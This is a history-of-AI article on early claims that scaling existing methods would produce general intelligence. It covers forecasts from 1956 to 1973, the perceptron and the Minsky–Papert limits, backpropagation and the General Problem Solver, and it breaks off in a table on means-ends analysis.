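# Earlier beliefs that scaling existing AI methods would produce general intelligence

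## Early predictions of general AI, and what betting on scale means

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a research field in the mid-1950s. From the start, some researchers wanted to build a machine with general intelligence, meaning one that could handle roughly the full range of problems that people can, instead of a single task such as playing checkers. Several times since then, researchers have believed that they already had the method for building one and needed only more of something, such as artificial neurons, hand-written rules or computer speed. Many people now believe something similar about neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of numerical weights. They expect that more data and more compute (the amount of calculation used to build or run a system) will give these programs general intelligence.

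A scaling bet is the belief that an existing method will reach general intelligence if it gets more of some input, with no new idea needed. Someone making this bet can still expect ordinary engineering along the way, such as fixing bugs, tuning settings and buying better chips, but not that a principle nobody has yet thought of must come first. Some views are hard to classify, and few of the early forecasters made clear whether they were betting on scale.

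Believing that general AI is possible is different from betting that scaling will produce it, though people often confuse the two. The field's founding document, a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, expresses only the belief that general AI is possible. The mathematician John McCarthy led the writing of it in August 1955. The National Academy of Sciences' *John McCarthy* (2024) quotes the proposal, which based the workshop on the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe learning and every other part of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to imitate them. The conjecture doesn't specify a method, let alone one that only needs to be scaled up, and a person could accept it and still think that writing the description would take a thousand years.

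A scaling bet is also different from the belief that general AI will come soon. If the right method already exists but needs a million times more compute than anyone can afford, and affordable compute doubles every two years, the wait is about forty years, since a million is about twenty doublings. Other people have thought general AI might be near because they hoped someone would find a missing idea. If they were wrong, their error is evidence about how hard it is to forecast discoveries, but rather weak evidence about what happens when someone adds compute to a method that already works.

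The dates in old forecasts carry little information anyway. Armstrong and Sotala, working from a database of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, found that the experts contradicted one another considerably and that their predictions looked the same as those of non-experts and as past failures. The most common prediction put AI 15 to 25 years away. What a forecaster was relying on is more useful to know, and four questions help to bring it out:

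1. Which input was to grow? It might be units in a network, rules, facts, positions searched per second or training compute. If the forecaster named no input, there was probably no scaling bet.
2. What did each further unit of the input cost, and did that cost stay put? Computer chips get cheaper, while an hour of a specialist's time does not. In some methods the need for the input also explodes: a program that tries every sequence of steps, with ten choices at each step, faces ten billion sequences at ten steps and a hundred billion billion at twenty. Donald Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, called this "combinatorial explosion" the "natural enemy" of the AI researcher.
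3. What did people measure as the input grew? One impressive demonstration gives a single point, and nobody can draw a trend through it.
4. How did the measure relate to general intelligence? Michie described a checkers program that learned to play as well as a good county player, far better than Arthur Samuel, who wrote it. That is a real measure of progress at checkers. Whether it measured progress toward anything wider was a separate matter.

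### What the forecasters of 1956–1973 claimed

Much of what people now repeat about early AI optimism comes from a few sentences by Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) studied past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that wanted to learn from them. He read or skimmed several histories of the field and traced many published predictions to their original texts. He placed the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, and found that few experts afterward discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, in part because they had learned from the earlier failures. He read the boom of the early 1980s as enthusiasm for narrow, commercially useful programs. This is compatible with the view in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that interest in AI, measured by money and attention, peaked in that decade. He also concluded that later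 writers commonly exaggerate the hype in some of the best-known quotations.

Simon made his most sweeping forecast on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, in a text he had produced with his colleague Allen Newell. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, claimed that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" the range of problems these machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". This was a prediction of general intelligence, but it gave no date. They also made four narrower predictions for the next ten years: a computer would be world chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology would take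 the form of computer programs or qualitative statements.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes Simon and Newell's reasoning at length. They separated well-structured problems, which a person can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure, from ill-structured ones, such as drafting a company's sick-leave policy. They argued that most decisions executives face are closer to the ill-structured kind. They believed that they now had "the elements of a theory" of how people solve such problems using heuristics (rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing success), and that any large, fast computer could run the same process. Their evidence was a program that learned to distinguish printed letters, a program of their own that found proofs of mathematical theorems, and some early work on chess, music, translation and engineering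 design. Simon warned the audience that successful examples were "still very few".

Simon and Newell thought that the basic method was in hand, which is half of a scaling bet, but it is hard to find an input that they expected to scale up. They expected the abilities of machines to "increase rapidly" because research was moving quickly. They were extrapolating from researchers' output, not from a quantity that anyone could buy or count. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* attributes a much clearer bet to them, that a system with enough structured facts and premises would eventually arrive at broad intelligence. The article quotes nothing to support this, and the 1957 argument relies on heuristics far more than on any quantity of facts.

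Colleagues objected at the time, including the mathematician Richard Bellman. His *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, in the same journal, proposed a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions. In their *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell summarised him as calling the predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. Simon did not back down, and when a computer scientist asked him for the reference four decades later, he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). That assessment was generous, since the chess prediction came true about thirty years late.

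In another famous prediction, from 1960, Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to apply the economic doctrine of comparative advantage, under which people and machines each end up with the jobs at which they are relatively better. Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in some kinds of unprogrammed problem solving, in face-to-face service, and in work that requires dealing flexibly with rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment.

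The context softens Simon's line less than Muehlhauser suggests. Comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, so it would leave people with jobs even if machines were better at everything. Simon's list therefore describes who would do which work in 1980 and doesn't limit what machines could do. He marked the difference by starting one sentence with "Technologically" and the next with "Economically". Still, a writer who expected machines to match human minds in general would probably have discussed more than how jobs would be divided. The safest reading is that Simon made a very broad claim about automation without much thought about general intelligence, and again without naming any input that was supposed to grow.

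Minsky, who later wrote an influential critique of simple neural networks, was more direct. In 1961, aged 33, he said that he was very optimistic and that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" (he died in 2016). By 1967 he had dropped the "may", writing that within a generation few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". As evidence he cited machines that played games, learned to play them, worked on abstract mathematical problems and dealt with expressions in ordinary language, which he called the beginnings. These were first successes in separate areas, and he did not explain, at least in that passage, how to get from them to the remaining compartments.

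Minsky came closest to naming an input to scale in a panel discussion in 1961. He said it remained possible, "although I doubt it", that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas, "just provided it had a larger memory". He had just observed that the 704 was solving problems an order of magnitude harder than it had two or three years earlier. The machine was the same model, so the gain must have come mostly from better programs. Minsky was suggesting that the hardware might already be nearly sufficient, rather than betting on more memory. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times faster than the 704. John Pierce, the executive director of research at Bell Labs, answered Minsky's wagers on the 704 by asking how long he would have to wait, and whether he would live that long.

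The most extreme quotation of the period is the least reliable. In November 1970, *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and that it would reach genius level within months of starting to educate itself. According to the histories that Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky denied the quotation in a long written rebuttal as soon as he saw the article. He still called it "made up" in an interview that appeared in a 1997 book.

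Minsky's denial alone would not settle much, since he may have been embarrassed by the forecast, but Darrach's article has other problems. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name throughout, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could travel about the moon for months without instructions from earth, when it could barely get along a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that the team never demonstrated anything for him because it was changing computer systems during his visit. Muehlhauser did not find a copy of Minsky's rebuttal, so we cannot compare the two versions line by line. The quotation is poor evidence of what Minsky believed, and Darrach's report that other AI researchers told him "give us 15 years" is poor evidence of what they believed.

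### The 1972 survey

Most early AI papers don't predict how fast the field would move, and Muehlhauser thinks the majority of researchers, who made no public forecasts, may have been more sceptical than Simon and Minsky. The one early survey gives this some support. In 1973 Michie reported the results of a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. By Muehlhauser's reading, 27% expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected them to take more than 50 years (percentages are rounded).

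About three in four of these researchers did not expect human-level machines before the 1990s. *Michie and overoptimism*, a post by the AI forecasting project AI Impacts, concluded that researchers had come to hold views similar to today's fairly soon after the earliest years, and had not simply predicted every year since Dartmouth that human-level AI was twenty years away.

The survey is limited evidence, though. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie wrote little about the method and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Only 63 people seem to have answered the question about dates. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that the poll apparently offered no options between 20 and 50 years, so a respondent who had 30 years in mind would have had to choose one of those. Nobody seems to have asked how confident the respondents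 were. By 1972 several early projects had already disappointed their backers, so the answers cannot show what the same people would have predicted in 1960. The poll also covered only timing, so a respondent who chose 20 years might have been counting on faster computers, better programs or a discovery.

### Optimists who were waiting for an idea

McCarthy is the best-documented case of a leading AI researcher who thought general AI might be close but was not betting on scale. Muehlhauser traced his much-quoted remark to a 1977 newspaper or magazine article, in which McCarthy said that future work would require "conceptual breakthroughs". "What you want is 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project," he explained, "and you want the Einsteins first." He estimated that it would take five to 500 years. The wording changes in later retellings. Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial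 Intelligence*, dates the remark to 1978 and adds two Maxwells and five Faradays. The 1977 version is more useful because it specifies that the new ideas must come before the money and staff of a large project.

McCarthy had held this view for at least five years by then. SAILDART (1972), part of an online archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory, contains notes he wrote to justify continued military funding. They give the same range of five to 500 years, because the main problems had "not been fully identified" and "some major stroke of genius is required and possibly more than one". If one stroke sufficed, human-level intelligence might follow in a few years. He also observed that machines did much better than people when a task needed only the mental mechanisms that researchers already understood. Success at such tasks would therefore be little evidence about the mechanisms still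 missing. This is the difficulty behind the fourth question, about what a measure has to do with general intelligence. A vague date suited McCarthy's request for long-term money, but a promise of quick results would have suited it as well, and he didn't make one.

Two later files fit the same pattern. In a file from May 1974 (SAILDART, 1974), he wrote that nobody could estimate when general AI would arrive, because breakthroughs had to come before researchers knew which programs to write. In a file from October 1973 (SAILDART, 1973), he compared two routes to AI. He advocated understanding intelligence and programming computers accordingly, which he thought most likely to succeed. The other route was to build a system that improved itself in ways its makers did not understand. He thought this might be dangerous, but that the attempts of the day were too primitive to worry about.

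All of these statements date from the 1970s, after the early hopes had faded, and McCarthy may have thought differently before. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded the Stanford project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade, and Muehlhauser guesses that McCarthy's expectations in those years resembled Simon's and Minsky's. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant in the Dartmouth workshop, is a better source for the early 1960s. He expected "remarkable advances" in heuristic programming within ten or twenty years, and was nearly certain that electronic components would shrink dramatically within a decade. But he suspected that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages would need a different type of computer, which might be very hard for people to design. Writing in 1963, he put the number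 of neurons in the human brain at about ten billion, against a few thousand in the best simulated networks, and added that even with ten billion circuit elements nobody would know how to connect them.

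## Perceptrons and larger networks, 1957–1969

Shannon doubted in 1963 that anyone would know how to connect ten billion circuit elements. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, had already proposed connecting the elements at random and letting the machine learn. He called the machine a perceptron. The US Office of Naval Research began funding the work in July 1957.

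Rosenblatt set out the theory in *The Perceptron* (1958), an article in *Psychological Review*. He assumed that the most important networks in the nervous system are largely random at birth, and that experience then changes the strength of their connections. Other theorists had designed networks of idealised neurons to carry out particular logical operations, and hoped to reach a realistic model of the brain by refining their designs. Rosenblatt argued that refinement could never account for biological intelligence, which required a different principle. Unlike McCarthy, who thought a breakthrough was still needed, he believed his theory probably supplied that principle.

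### How a perceptron learns

A simple perceptron that sorts pictures into two classes, say squares and circles, has three kinds of parts and a training rule:

1. Input points. The picture falls on a grid of sensors, each of which is on or off.
2. Association units. Each takes signals from a few input points, which the builder picks at random. Some of the connections push the unit toward firing and others push against it, and the unit fires if the total reaches a set level. Training never changes these connections.
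3. A response unit. It multiplies each association unit's signal (1 for firing, 0 for not firing) by a weight and adds up the results. If the total exceeds a threshold, θ, the answer is yes; otherwise it is no.
4. The error-correction rule. A trainer shows the machine a picture and checks the answer. After a right answer nothing changes. After a wrong no, the weight of every association unit that fired goes up by 1 and θ goes down by 1. After a wrong yes, the changes go the other way.

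Rosenblatt's 1958 models used cruder training rules than the error-correction rule that later became standard. In one model, an association unit gained strength whenever it was active and kept the gain indefinitely.

For example, suppose there are two association units, A and B, and the machine should answer yes when at least one of them fires. Both weights and θ start at 0. When only A fires, the total is 0, which doesn't exceed θ, so the machine wrongly answers no. The correction raises A's weight to 1 and lowers θ to −1. When neither unit fires, the total of 0 now exceeds θ, so the machine wrongly answers yes, and the correction raises θ back to 0. Showing the machine B alone and then neither unit leads to the same two corrections, this time raising B's weight to 1. After these four corrections, both weights are 1, θ is 0 and every answer is right.

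The perceptron convergence theorem guarantees that this process ends if some setting of the weights and threshold gives the right answer for every training picture. A short proof represents the weights as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each weight, counting the threshold as one more weight. This arrow starts at length zero. Each picture is also an arrow, made from the signals of its association units and reversed if the right answer is no. The machine is right about a picture when the picture's arrow and the weights' arrow are less than 90 degrees apart, and each correction adds the picture's arrow to the weights' arrow.

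Let γ be the shortest distance that any picture's arrow extends along a correct setting, drawn as an arrow of length 1. Each correction moves the weights at least γ in that direction, so after *n* corrections their arrow is at least *n*γ long. The machine makes a correction only when the weights' arrow and the picture's arrow are at 90 degrees or more. By Pythagoras, each correction therefore adds at most *R*² to the squared length of the weights' arrow, where *R* is the length of the longest picture arrow. So *n*²γ² is at most *nR*², and the machine makes at most (*R*/γ)² corrections.

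The theorem does not cover cases where no correct setting exists, or pictures outside the training set. If the two classes are very hard to separate, γ is tiny, and training may be guaranteed to end only after a very large number of corrections.

### The machine and the claims for it

Rosenblatt first ran the perceptron as a program on an IBM 704, and a hardware version, the Mark I, followed. According to the online account *Mark I Perceptron*, the Mark I had 400 photocells in a 20-by-20 grid, 512 association units and eight response units, and motors turned knobs to adjust the weights. Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory's *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* is dated 15 February 1960. The machine's press demonstration was on 23 June, according to SNAC's archive catalogue entry *Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, Inc. MARK I Perceptron press conference records, 1960*.

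Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* attaches one of the famous headlines, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself" (New York Times, 13 July 1958), to the Mark I, but reporters that summer were probably describing a simulation and a plan. Once there was hardware to test, Albert Murray, an engineer on the project, wrote with more restraint in *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation* (1961) that the Mark I "can be taught to recognize simple graphic forms".

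Rosenblatt (1958) was less restrained in the laboratory's magazine, announcing that the world was about to see a machine that could perceive, recognise and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". The article's figures were for a much narrower task. He calculated that a perceptron with 100 association units for each of its two answers, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would have a 92% chance of correctly identifying a picture it had seen before and an 85% chance with a new square or circle. Both figures would settle at 88.7% with unlimited training, but would approach 100% with more association units. He marvelled at how few units this took compared with the brain's ten billion nerve cells, and reported that simulations on the 704 had confirmed all the main predictions.

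This is closer to a bet on scaling than anything Simon or Minsky said in those years. Rosenblatt named an input, the number of association units, and had a curve relating it to performance. But the curve measured how well the machine could tell one shape from another, and he gave no argument that accuracy at this would lead to other human abilities. He also didn't think more units would fix everything. He admitted that the then-current design could not form classes by itself, because without an experimenter it drifted into giving the same answer to every picture. This limitation is hard to reconcile with the article's opening promise.

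The New York Times went further, reporting on 8 July 1958 that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* attributes a similar claim to Rosenblatt, that one could build conscious brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line. As worded, the claim is about what is possible, like the Dartmouth conjecture, and gives no date. When asked what a perceptron could not do, Rosenblatt named love, hope and despair, according to *perceptron* (Dobson and Mosteirin, 2025), a book that reuses press text. His list includes almost nothing that people would call intellectual work.

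By 1962 Rosenblatt was more careful. In the preface to *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) complained about how newspapers had handled the announcement and conceded that his early reports had lacked mathematical rigour. He also recommended a critical article by Minsky as an entertaining statement of the views of "the loyal opposition".

### What one layer of weights cannot do

The best-known limit of the perceptron concerns exclusive-or, the rule that says yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose each input feeds the response unit directly, with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. To be right in all four cases, the weights must satisfy four inequalities:

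| Inputs that are on | Right answer | Requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| neither | no | 0 ≤ θ |
| first only | yes | *w*₁ > θ |
| second only | yes | *w*₂ > θ |
| both | no | *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two requirements for yes gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2θ. Adding the two for no gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ 2θ. These contradict each other, so no weights work, however long the perceptron is trained.

This limitation is easy to get around, though people often repeat it as if it were the whole case against perceptrons. The solution is to add one association unit that fires when both inputs are on and has a weight of −2. With the other two weights at 1 and θ at 0, both inputs together produce 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the perceptron correctly answers no. The important question is how many input points a single association unit has to cover. Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert, a mathematician, built a theory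 on this question in *Perceptrons* (1969).

*Perceptrons* defines the order of a yes-or-no property of pictures (a "predicate") as the smallest number *k* such that some perceptron can compute the property using any number of association units that each cover at most *k* points. Exclusive-or has order 2. Convexity has an order of only 3, although it looks like a fact about a whole figure. A figure is not convex if three points lie in a line with the outer two inside the figure and the middle one outside. The designer can therefore provide a unit for every three points in a line, have it fire on this pattern, and set the threshold so that a single firing unit produces a no. This works on a grid of any size. The number of units could still be large, since the Mark I's 400 points form about 10.6 million triples, though most of these aren't in a line.

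Parity is much worse. The parity property holds when the number of points that are on is odd, so exclusive-or is parity for two points. Parity for *n* points has order *n*, which means that at least one association unit must cover every point. The proof runs as follows:

1. Replace every association unit with simpler ones called masks. A mask fires when all the points in its set are on. Any unit that covers *k* points is equivalent to a weighted sum of masks that cover at most *k*.
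2. Rearranging the points never changes the parity. So average the weights over all possible rearrangements. The averaged machine still gives right answers, because an average of totals that all exceed θ also exceeds θ. Now all masks of the same size have the same weight.
3. If *m* points are on, the number of masks of size *i* that fire is the number of ways of choosing *i* points out of *m*. This is a polynomial in *m* of degree *i*. The machine's total is then a polynomial in *m*, and its degree is at most the size of the largest mask.
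4. The total has to be below θ when *m* is 0, above it when *m* is 1, below it when *m* is 2, and so on up to *n* (adjust θ slightly if any total lands on it). The polynomial crosses the level θ at least *n* times, so its degree is at least *n*, and some mask covers all *n* points.

For two points, this amounts to saying that a straight line can't go from below a level to above it and back again.

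If every point outside a given group is switched off, the perceptron must still compute parity for that group, so it needs a mask that covers exactly those points. A perceptron made of masks therefore needs one for every possible group, which means three masks for two points, 1,023 for ten, and 1,048,575 (2^20 − 1) for twenty. For the Mark I's 400 points it would need more than 10^120. The designer could avoid this by providing a single association unit that computes the parity of all the points, but then the designer would have solved the problem and left the machine nothing to learn.

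The weights grow as well. For the totals for yes and no to differ by at least 1, the smallest weights that work are 1 for each single point, −2 for each pair and 4 for each triple, doubling in size with each added point. The mask that covers all twenty points needs a weight of −524,288. The error-correction rule changes this weight only after a mistake on the one picture in which every point is on, and then only by 1. Starting from zero, the machine would have to get that picture wrong at least 524,288 times.

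Minsky and Papert considered such cases typical. They concluded that for grids of more than about 20 points, no simple analogue device could store the full range of weights, and the Mark I stored its weights in knobs. In some cases storing the weights takes more memory than storing every figure in the class, which makes it hard to say that the machine has learned a general rule. They also thought the convergence theorem was empty as a guarantee, because a machine with finitely many settings could find a right one by trying them all. The real question is how much faster the machine learns than it would by trying every setting.

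### Why more units did not help

Connectedness, the property of being all in one piece, is harder to dismiss as a mathematician's puzzle than parity is, because people readily see it in simple figures. Suppose that no association unit covers an area wider than some limit, and that a figure has three parallel bars much longer than that limit. At each end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar. The figure is in one piece if the two links join different pairs of bars, and in two pieces if they join the same pair, because the third bar is then loose.

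The total for a figure in two pieces must be at or below θ. Moving either the left or the right link alone connects the figure, so each move must raise the total above θ. No unit is wide enough to cover both ends, so each move changes the total by the same amount whatever is at the other end. Moving both links must therefore raise the total even further above θ, and the machine will classify the figure as connected, although it is in two pieces again. This is the exclusive-or contradiction, with the ends of the bars as the two inputs.

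This proof assumes that each unit covers a compact area, so it doesn't apply to a unit that covers a few widely scattered points. Minsky and Papert handled that case with a grid in which every odd-numbered row is filled in. The figure is connected only if each even-numbered row has at least one point that bridges the rows on either side. They proved that checking *m* such rows, each 4*m*² points long, requires a unit that covers at least *m* points. The grid contains about 8*m*³ points, so the order of connectedness grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of points, and no fixed order is enough for every grid. For a 100-by-100 grid with its opposite edges joined, Minsky and Papert said that the units would each have to cover many hundreds of points. A step-by-step program that moves around the figure and stores just two positions can determine whether it is connected on a grid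 of any size.

These results don't contradict Rosenblatt's curve. His machine told squares from circles by how much a new picture overlapped with earlier ones, and with more units it could estimate the overlap better. He said that the classes had to meet "certain conditions of similarity". Connectedness doesn't meet them, since removing a single point can cut a figure in two, and two connected figures may have no points in common. Rosenblatt had also shown that, as the grid grows, its size soon stops affecting the share of association units that a picture activates. This would help a perceptron scale if its performance depended on that share. But recognizing connectedness depends on how many points each unit covers, and the number required grows with the grid.

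Random wiring made the problem worse. If each association unit covers ten of the Mark I's 400 points, there are about 2.6 × 10^19 possible sets of points, but the machine had only 512 units. A random sample may include useful units for an easy task, but for a hard one the designer must either know which units to include or include an impossible number of them.

According to Minsky and Papert, experience agreed with the theory. They wrote that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with such machines, with generally disappointing results. They said the machines did well on very simple problems but quickly got worse as the problems got harder, and making them bigger or running them longer usually didn't help much. This was the general impression of two critics, not a measured trend, but the record of Rosenblatt's own group doesn't refute it. In the 1960s the group built Tobermory, a perceptron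 for speech with 1,600 inputs, 1,000 association units and 12,000 adjustable weights. It had about twice as many association units as the Mark I and could eventually tell apart pairs of syllables spoken by different people, but this was still far from understanding speech. Minsky and Papert complained about experiments that ignored limits which would appear "as soon as the small model is scaled up to a usable size".

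### Training more than one layer

Adding more units of the same limited kind failed, but stacking layers of adjustable units can work, as exclusive-or shows. One middle unit fires when at least one input is on, and another fires when both are. The output unit subtracts the second signal from the first, which gives the right answer. The same method computes parity on twenty points with twenty middle units instead of a million masks. The first unit fires if at least one point is on, the second if at least two are, and so on. Their output weights alternate between +1 and −1, so the total is 1 when the number of points that are on is odd and 0 when it is even.

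The order theorem still holds, since each of the twenty units covers all twenty points. The saving comes from letting the middle units add up weighted evidence instead of firing only when a whole set of points is on. Minsky and Papert knew that such machines were more powerful, and noted that one could build a universal computer entirely out of threshold units, but they doubted that this helped. In the book's last chapter they said there was no reason to think that the perceptron's virtues, including its learning theorem, would carry over to many layers. Their "intuitive judgment" was that the extension was "sterile", though they called confirming or rejecting this an important research problem.

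Networks with middle layers were hard to train. The error-correction rule requires the correct output of each unit it adjusts, which the trainer knows for the output units but not for the middle ones. A threshold unit is also either on or off, so a small change to one of its weights usually has no effect, and the trainer can't tell which way to adjust the weight. In his 1962 book, Rosenblatt tried to send corrections back through the layers with a procedure that chose partly at random which inner connections to change.

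Backpropagation solved the problem by replacing the on-or-off threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in a weight has a small effect on the output. It then uses the chain rule to work out how much each weight contributed to the error. If a weight *u* affects a middle unit *h*, and *h* affects the output *o*, then the effect of *u* on the error is the product of the effects of *u* on *h*, *h* on *o*, and *o* on the error. The machine calculates these effects backward from the output, one layer at a time, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Several people worked out versions of the method, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986.

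By the definition in this reference, anyone who predicted in 1960 that more association units would be enough was wrong, because a new idea had to come first. The looser expectation that large networks of simple learning units would work was closer to the truth, though its holders couldn't have said how to train them.

### Whether the book ended the research

According to a popular story, Minsky and Papert stopped neural network research with a theorem, and the field did not revive until the 1980s. Papert accepted some of this. His essay *One AI or Many?* (Papert, 1988) retold the history as the tale of Snow White, with AI based on computer programs as the jealous sister, who received all the kingdom's rewards for the next decade. People had read *Perceptrons* as proof that the neural network approach to modelling the mind was dead. Papert said the book had shown only that one-layer perceptrons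 had very serious limits, and he admitted that what it suggested beyond that was misleading.

Several facts count against the popular story that the book ended neural network research. Minsky was criticising the approach in print by 1961, and by Minsky and Papert's account the experiments had been disappointing for years before the book came out. Olazaran (1993), in *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy*, calls the training of multilayer networks a "reverse salient", a term for the lagging part of a front that holds up everything else, and this obstacle would have existed without the book. Olazaran also describes separately how Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford, a group at the Stanford Research Institute, and Rosenblatt's group left the controversy. He argues that the verdict against neural networks owed much to the rise of symbolic AI, which works by manipulating explicit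 symbols and rules and had won control of funding and prestige. On this view, the book's theorems gave respectable reasons for a decision that also had other causes.

Both accounts can be partly right. The proofs were about one layer, and people who had read them could see that, but many had not. Minsky joked in 1994 that the book was like the Necronomicon, an imaginary book of magic in horror stories, because people often cited it and never read it. A book's reputation for having proved something impossible can discourage funders, whatever it actually proved. It is much harder to show that more money would have led anyone to train a useful multilayer network on the computers of 1970. At most, the evidence supports the claim that the book sped up a retreat that had already begun.

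Minsky had considered scaling up neural networks himself before he became a critic of the idea. In 1951, as a student, he built a learning machine with about 40 artificial neurons. In a New Yorker profile thirty years later, he recalled the naive hope that a "big enough network" might get lucky and learn to picture things in its head. He gave up because he decided that either the idea was bad or it would take thousands or millions of neurons, which he couldn't afford.

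### The 1988 epilogue

In 1988, after interest in neural networks had revived, Minsky and Papert reissued the book with a new prologue and epilogue that extended their doubts to multilayer networks. They argued that backpropagation is a form of hill-climbing, which makes whatever small change improves the result and may get stuck where no small change helps. The published successes were on very small problems, and nobody had shown how training time or the size of the weights would grow on large ones. Minsky and Papert suspected that the growth would make large problems impractical. They thought the brain's powers come from many small specialised networks with particular connections between them, not from one large uniform network.

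Minsky and Papert's forecast has done badly. Networks trained by backpropagation have since grown to billions of weights, improving as they grew, and getting stuck during training has been much less of a problem in large networks than the two men feared. Their theorems still hold, but most tasks people want done evidently don't resemble parity.

One of Minsky and Papert's claims from 1969 has lasted better, that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure". Modern networks do have prior structure, since their designers choose the pattern of connections with care. But that structure is far more general than the hand-picked features Minsky and Papert had in mind, and it does not divide the network into specialists. In *Foreword*, a note on his introduction to the latest reissue of *Perceptrons*, Bottou (2017) calls whether the book killed perceptron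 research "the wrong question". He would rather know what Minsky and Papert understood that was missing from the neural network research of the 1960s and 1980s, and he thinks it is probably missing from deep learning too.

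## The General Problem Solver and search, 1957–1973

While Rosenblatt was trying to build a machine that learned from pictures, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon were studying the kind of thinking that people can describe aloud, such as proving a theorem. Their method was heuristic search, in which a program uses rules of thumb to choose which sequences of steps to try first. *The Logic Theory Machine* (Newell and Simon, 1956) described their first such program, the Logic Theorist. They had simulated it by hand before it ran on a computer, according to KubeDojo's *The Logic Theorist and GPS*.

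The Logic Theorist looked for proofs in the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". It took its theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. Newell, Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw reported in 1957 that it had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter. This was an achievement, but the program's rules of thumb came mostly from its designers' reflections on how they did logic themselves and were no use for anything else.

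The three men then asked college students to solve logic problems while thinking aloud, and wrote a new program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), to reproduce what the students said and did. They presented it in Paris in June 1959, and the magazine Computers and Automation (1959) printed their paper the following month.

Newell, Shaw and Simon had two reasons to think that the method was general. First, it came from human thinking. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) had already proposed that a theory of problem solving should explain which processes people use, and a program that copied those processes might solve whatever problems people can. Second, GPS kept its rules of thumb separate from its subject matter, which was the reason they gave for the name. The same rules could work on logic or algebra once somebody had described the subject to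 the program. They pointed out that chess, integration and even writing computer programs could be treated as the same kind of problem, and saw "some hope" that GPS might manage the common-sense thinking of daily life.

O'Reilly's *GPS*, a chapter from a programming textbook, summarizes the vision as one program that could solve any problem "given a suitable description of the problem", a condition that proved very important.

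### How GPS solved a problem

Somebody first had to describe the subject to GPS in four parts:

- Objects, which are the things to change, such as chess positions or logical expressions.
- Operators, which turn one object into another, as a legal move turns one chess position into the next. An operator may work only on objects of a certain form.
- Differences, which are the ways in which two objects can fail to match, ranked from the hardest to remove to the easiest.
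- A table of connections, which lists the operators that affect each difference.

GPS then worked with three types of goal, each of which could set up others:

1. To transform object *a* into object *b*, compare them and find the most important difference. Set the goal of reducing it, and then the goal of transforming the result into *b*.
2. To reduce a difference, look up an operator in the table of connections and set the goal of applying it.
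3. To apply an operator, check whether the object has the right form. If it doesn't, set the goal of transforming it into that form, which leads back to the first type.

Newell, Shaw and Simon called this means-ends analysis, and illustrated it with a parent taking a son to nursery school. The difference between the current situation and the goal is distance, which a car can reduce. The car won't start, so it needs a battery. A repair shop has batteries but doesn't know that the parent needs one, so the parent needs a telephone.

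Their example from logic was to rewrite "R, and if not P then Q" as "Q or P, and R". GPS had twelve operators for logic, and three matter here. The first swaps the two sides of an "and" or an "or". The second rewrites "A or B" as "not both not-A and not-B". The third rewrites "if A then B" as "not-A or B".

| Expression | Most important difference from the target | What GPS did |
| --- | --- | --- |
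| R and (if not P then Q) | R is on the left and should be on the right | Swapped the two sides |
| (if not P then Q) and R | The left part has "if" and should have "or" | Tried the second operator and dropped it, then used the third |
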